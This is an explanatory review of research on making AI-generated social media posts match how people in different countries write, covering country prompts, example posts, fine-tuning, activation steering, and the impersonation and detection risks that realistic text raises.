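Researchers have tried to narrow the gap between AI-written and human text by changing the prompt, training models further on text by local people, and adjusting a model's internal signals while it generates text. They usually checked whether the output had moved closer to human text or seemed more local. None of these tests measured the gap separately for each country, so a remedy may make posts more like human ones without correcting how they differ between countries.

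### Naming the country

The easiest remedy is to add a line to the prompt that states the user's country. Veselovsky and colleagues tested this with two-option questions, such as whether George or Sergey is a common name where the user lives. They asked each question in English with a line such as "I live in Russia", and in the local language, such as Russian, without that line. Accuracy was higher for the English version with the country, by 35 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B and 22 points for the larger Gemma 2 27B. The largest gap was 68 points, for Aya 8B on questions in Bengali. Part of the advantage may come from the switch to English, because a model that reads Bengali poorly would do better in English even if the extra line had no effect.

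Naming the country doesn't help every model. On the etiquette test, where GPT-5 scored suspiciously low, Borah and colleagues found that naming the country raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy by about 7 percentage points but lowered GPT-5's by about 5.

The extra line also made stories more stereotyped and slightly more alike. For Gemma 2 9B, the average similarity between stories rose from 0.337 to 0.368, where 1 means the same content.

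### Adding real examples

A prompt can also include real posts as examples of how people write. Pagan and colleagues added material to their prompts in stages and measured how accurately a classifier could tell the AI replies from human ones. A description of the user made almost no difference. Adding ten of the user's own replies lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding related posts from the user's history lowered it by another 2 to 10.

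But the replies that sounded more human were less similar in content to what the user had actually written. On Bluesky, the median similarity fell from 0.34 with the description-only prompt to 0.28 with the best set-up. It fell from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit and from 0.18 to 0.16 on X.

Pagan and colleagues then had each model write 20 replies to the same message and tested two ways of picking one. Picking the reply that looked most human lowered the classifier's accuracy by a further 5 to 10 points in most cases. Picking the one closest in content to the real reply raised the similarity on Reddit to 0.36. The two methods picked the same reply only 5% to 10% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance. Picking by content requires the human reply, so it can't be used to write new posts.

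The India–UK comparison fits this pattern. When each prompt included a real post, GPT-4 reproduced the differences between the countries in length and readability, but not in the use of words about work. Models seem to pick up a forum's style from local examples more easily than its concerns.

### Fine-tuning on questions from three countries

Fine-tuning uses many more examples and changes the model itself. Borah and colleagues tried it on Llama 3 8B for Brazil, the UK and the Philippines. They chose these countries because the model matched people there poorly and there was enough data.

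They compared two methods. Full fine-tuning can change all of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. An adapter leaves those weights alone and learns a small correction to them. In low-rank adaptation, the type used here, the correction to a grid of weights W is the product of two much thinner grids, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 grid holds about 16.8 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the adapter has only 131,072 numbers to train, or 0.8% as many. Training therefore takes fewer computing resources and preserves most of what the model gained from earlier training.

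Some training questions came from Yahoo! Answers. There were too few of them, so the researchers swapped words and substituted synonyms until they had 1,000 per country. Others came from the subreddits r/brazil, r/askuk and r/philippines. The model learned either to write a question that a person from the country might ask or to reply to a remark with a question. GPT-4o wrote the remarks. For a question about which book featured a character called the spag yeti, for example, it wrote a remark about reminiscing over old children's books.

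Fine-tuning cut the distance between the model's questions and human ones by up to 50%. Adapters worked better than full fine-tuning, Reddit data better than Yahoo data, and the conversational format better than the direct one. With the best set-up, the questions for Brazil were closest in style to the human average, almost matching it, followed by those for the UK and the Philippines.

The human questions in this test came from Yahoo! Answers, so the models trained on Reddit can't have succeeded by memorising them. But they may have learned how people ask questions online in general, rather than how Brazilians or Filipinos do. Borah and colleagues report no notable difference between training on one country and training on all three together, which also suggests that much of the improvement came from reducing a general machine style. In Zhang, Xu and Zhang's survey experiment, fine-tuning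 flattened the differences between countries. Comparing the three countries with one another before and after training would show whether that happened here too.

Fine-tuning helped much less with topics. The researchers trained 24 versions of the model, covering every combination of method, data, format and country grouping. Only two matched the human topic rankings better than the original model with a persona prompt, with correlations of 0.43 and 0.32 compared with 0.26 for prompting. Seventeen of the 24 had negative correlations, and the average was −0.10.

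The two successes are unlikely to be pure luck, since both used adapters, Reddit data and the conversational format, the combination that also worked best for style. But the human rankings for all three countries are among those that appear to be tied topics listed alphabetically, so the rise in correlation is weak evidence that the model had learned what people care about.

The training method also affected how well the model handled a new task. When the researchers told the models to be curious about culture and gave them 70 statements, the adapter version responded with a question 75% of the time, the fully fine-tuned version 20% of the time, and the original model never. Full fine-tuning had probably tied the new behavior too closely to the wording of the training prompts.

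A local style also doesn't guarantee local knowledge. In one reply about hospitality in the Philippines, the adapter version mentioned "amor-proper" and explained it as love. The Filipino term is *amor propio*, which means self-respect.

### Fine-tuning on German and English replies

*Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* applies fine-tuning to social media posts themselves. The researchers collected German and English replies to political posts on X from the first half of 2023. They gave Qwen3 8B three earlier posts with a user's replies, then a fourth post to answer. They tried the model with this prompt alone and after fine-tuning it separately in each language on 5,000 examples. They tested the fine-tuned models on users who were not in the training data.

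The table shows how similar each version's replies were to human ones. Each score compares the averages of many features, and 1 is a perfect match.

| Features compared | German, prompted | German, fine-tuned | English, prompted | English, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity, style and tone | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Grammar and names | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Topic, emotion and sentiment | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
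| Mix of meanings | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

Fine-tuning improved the results on every measure, most of all on how the replies were spread across clusters of similar content. But the scores compare only averages, so they would not show a loss of variety.

A classifier could still tell prompted, fine-tuned and human replies apart better than chance. Its F1 scores in German were 0.83 for prompted replies, 0.69 for fine-tuned ones and 0.67 for human ones, and the English scores were slightly lower. If it had recognised every prompted reply but guessed between the other two kinds, it would have scored about 0.5 on each. Fine-tuning therefore removed much of the difference from human writing, but not all of it.

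The two languages in this study can't be treated as representing two countries. The German and English collections differ in subject and timing, and the researchers advise against comparing them directly. All the replies are about politics.

### Which users a model learns to copy

A fine-tuned model imitates the people in its training data, who may be a small and unusual part of a country's population. In *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2026) trained adapters for Llama 3.2 3B on politicians' posts on X and other users' replies, in English and German. They kept only the most active accounts, because these provide enough examples to learn from. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* instead removed the most active users.

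The table shows what share of the words in the generated texts matched the real text, and how long the generated replies were compared with real ones.

| Measure | English, prompted | English, fine-tuned | German, prompted | German, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching words, politicians' posts | 16% | 29% | 18% | 24% |
| Matching words, users' replies | 17% | 39% | 10% | 15% |
| Length of users' replies | 132% | 92% | 196% | 79% |

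The English replies improved most, going from almost twice the proper length to about a fifth too short, while the German ones remained poor. Münker and colleagues suggest that the model had seen more English during its original training. The data they collected may also matter. They started with 17.8 million English replies and only 185,000 German ones, so the most active English accounts were probably much more active than the most active German ones.

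Repetition may also partly explain the English result. Matching 39% of the words is surprisingly good, because a political post can have many reasonable replies. If very active accounts keep repeating the same slogans, a model can match many words just by learning those slogans. It would then imitate those accounts well but everyone else in the country poorly.

Münker and colleagues recommend testing simulated users against real ones before drawing conclusions from a simulation. They divide a simulated network into two parts: how users respond to the messages they see and how the platform chooses which messages to show them. Researchers would measure how far each part departs from real data, report those errors alongside their findings, and repeat the test whenever the setting changes. By this standard, a model that imitates Americans well on X would need a new test before anyone used it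 to simulate Germans on X or Americans on Reddit.

Following this advice would show how large the gap is in a particular simulation, but wouldn't narrow it. It also requires human posts from every simulated country, and these are hardest to get for the countries that models probably represent worst.

### Strengthening country-related features

Researchers can steer a model without retraining it by changing its calculations as it writes. At each step, a model represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Veselovsky and colleagues recorded the average activations for questions with and without a cultural cue, such as a country's name, and used the difference to steer the model towards that culture. They report that the steered stories were as varied as stories written without a country in the prompt, and less stereotyped than stories written with one.

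In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for the separate concepts behind such a push. Because a single activation usually contributes to many unrelated concepts, they used sparse autoencoders, small networks that translate the activations into a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as tea.

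The method has four steps:

1. Feed the model 4,334 statements about customs in 22 countries and record how strongly each feature responds. About half of the statements came from an existing collection, and GPT-4.1 wrote the rest.
2. Keep the features that reveal most about which country a statement describes. A feature for breakfast that responds equally to every country is dropped.
3. Average the remaining features for each country to get its profile, then subtract the average profile of the other countries.
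4. Convert the result back into a list of activations, v, and add it to the model's own activations, h, as it writes:

h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength of the push. In a made-up example from the paper, the average responses of three features are as follows.

| Feature | Japan | US | UK | Push towards the UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 4.67 | 0 | 0 | −2.33 |
| Baseball | 0 | 4.33 | 0 | −2.17 |
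| Tea | 1.67 | 0 | 5.00 | +4.17 |

The subtraction keeps what distinguishes a country rather than what is common there, so the method inherently tends to exaggerate. Steering towards the UK, for example, adds tea and suppresses rice and baseball, although people in Britain eat plenty of rice.

The features also reflect what people write about a country. Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey share a feature for olives and olive oil. The most distinctive features for Russia concern sanctions and international relations, while those for France and Italy concern food and culture. A post steered towards Russia might therefore sound more like foreign news coverage than like a Russian's everyday post.

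### How well steering worked

Khanuja and colleagues tested steering on three small open models, using creative prompts such as a story about a boy and his kite. Two language models judged which of two texts was more faithful to the culture and which mentioned rarer cultural details, and a disagreement counted as a tie. In the best set-up, which used Gemma 2 9B, steering without naming the country was judged more faithful than naming the country alone in 48% of comparisons and less faithful in 24%. Its cultural details were judged rarer in 53% and more common in 17%. Combining the two methods beat naming the country alone in 55% of comparisons on faithfulness and 59% on rarity.

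The benefit varied by country. With steering alone, Thailand had 19 wins and 3 losses in 25 comparisons on faithfulness, and India had 15 wins and 5 losses. Egypt had 5 wins and 11 losses, and Israel had 5 wins and 10 losses. Both had more wins than losses once the prompt also named the country. Khanuja and colleagues suggest that steering alone was not enough to identify these two countries.

These results probably overstate how well steering works. The researchers chose the steering strength for each country by looking for the weakest one that scored higher than naming the country, which biases the comparison in favour of steering. Using language models as judges is another weakness, because in *JuICE* even the best model did poorly at finding the cultural errors that native speakers had marked.

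Steering also reduced the models' tendency to write as if for Americans or Britons. When the prompt named no country, 60% of Gemma 2 9B's responses were closest to the profile of the US or the UK. On an index where 0 means that all 22 countries are equally common, the score fell from 0.333 to 0.115 when the prompt named a country and to 0.051 with steering alone. But the index relies on the same features that steering strengthens, so some of the drop with steering was bound to happen.

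Sample texts show how stronger cultural detail can turn into stereotype. When the prompt for a review of an imaginary gadget named India but used no steering, the model invented a tea brewer. With steering added, it invented a divine flute from the house of Lord Krishna. In the Egyptian kite story, naming the country produced a boy called Youssef with a red and gold kite. Steering added hieroglyphs and an image of the god Horus, and the narrator was called Ka-Ra. The judges rated the steered text as more faithful in both cases.

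An Indian or Egyptian reader might well disagree. The judges scored faithfulness, rarity and fluency, but not stereotyping or variety, so a text would score well for containing many unusual cultural references. Khanuja and colleagues acknowledge that pushing too strongly could produce caricatures. Real posts seldom contain so many references, and a score that compared the number of references with the number in human posts would penalise both too many and too few.

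Steering also requires access to a model's internal calculations. Researchers can apply it to open models, but ordinary users of ChatGPT or Claude cannot.

### Imitation and deception

A model that imitates local people more closely also makes them easier to impersonate. Münker and colleagues trained their models on public posts whose writers had not agreed to this use. They released neither the data nor the trained models, because others could use them to fabricate convincing posts attributed to real people.

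Realistic posts also help people who run fake accounts. *When Detection Fails* examines this risk with 505,159 generated English posts on controversial topics. Text from fine-tuned models was closer to human writing and much harder to identify with detection software. When the text came from an unmodified model, people correctly judged whether a person or a machine had written it 61.2% of the time. With fine-tuned models this fell to 53.9%, little better than guessing.

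Fine-tuning could therefore reduce bias in research while making machine text harder to count on social media. Stricter detection would also have drawbacks. The researchers warn that detectors may wrongly flag some groups of writers more often than others, for example depending on their language skill.
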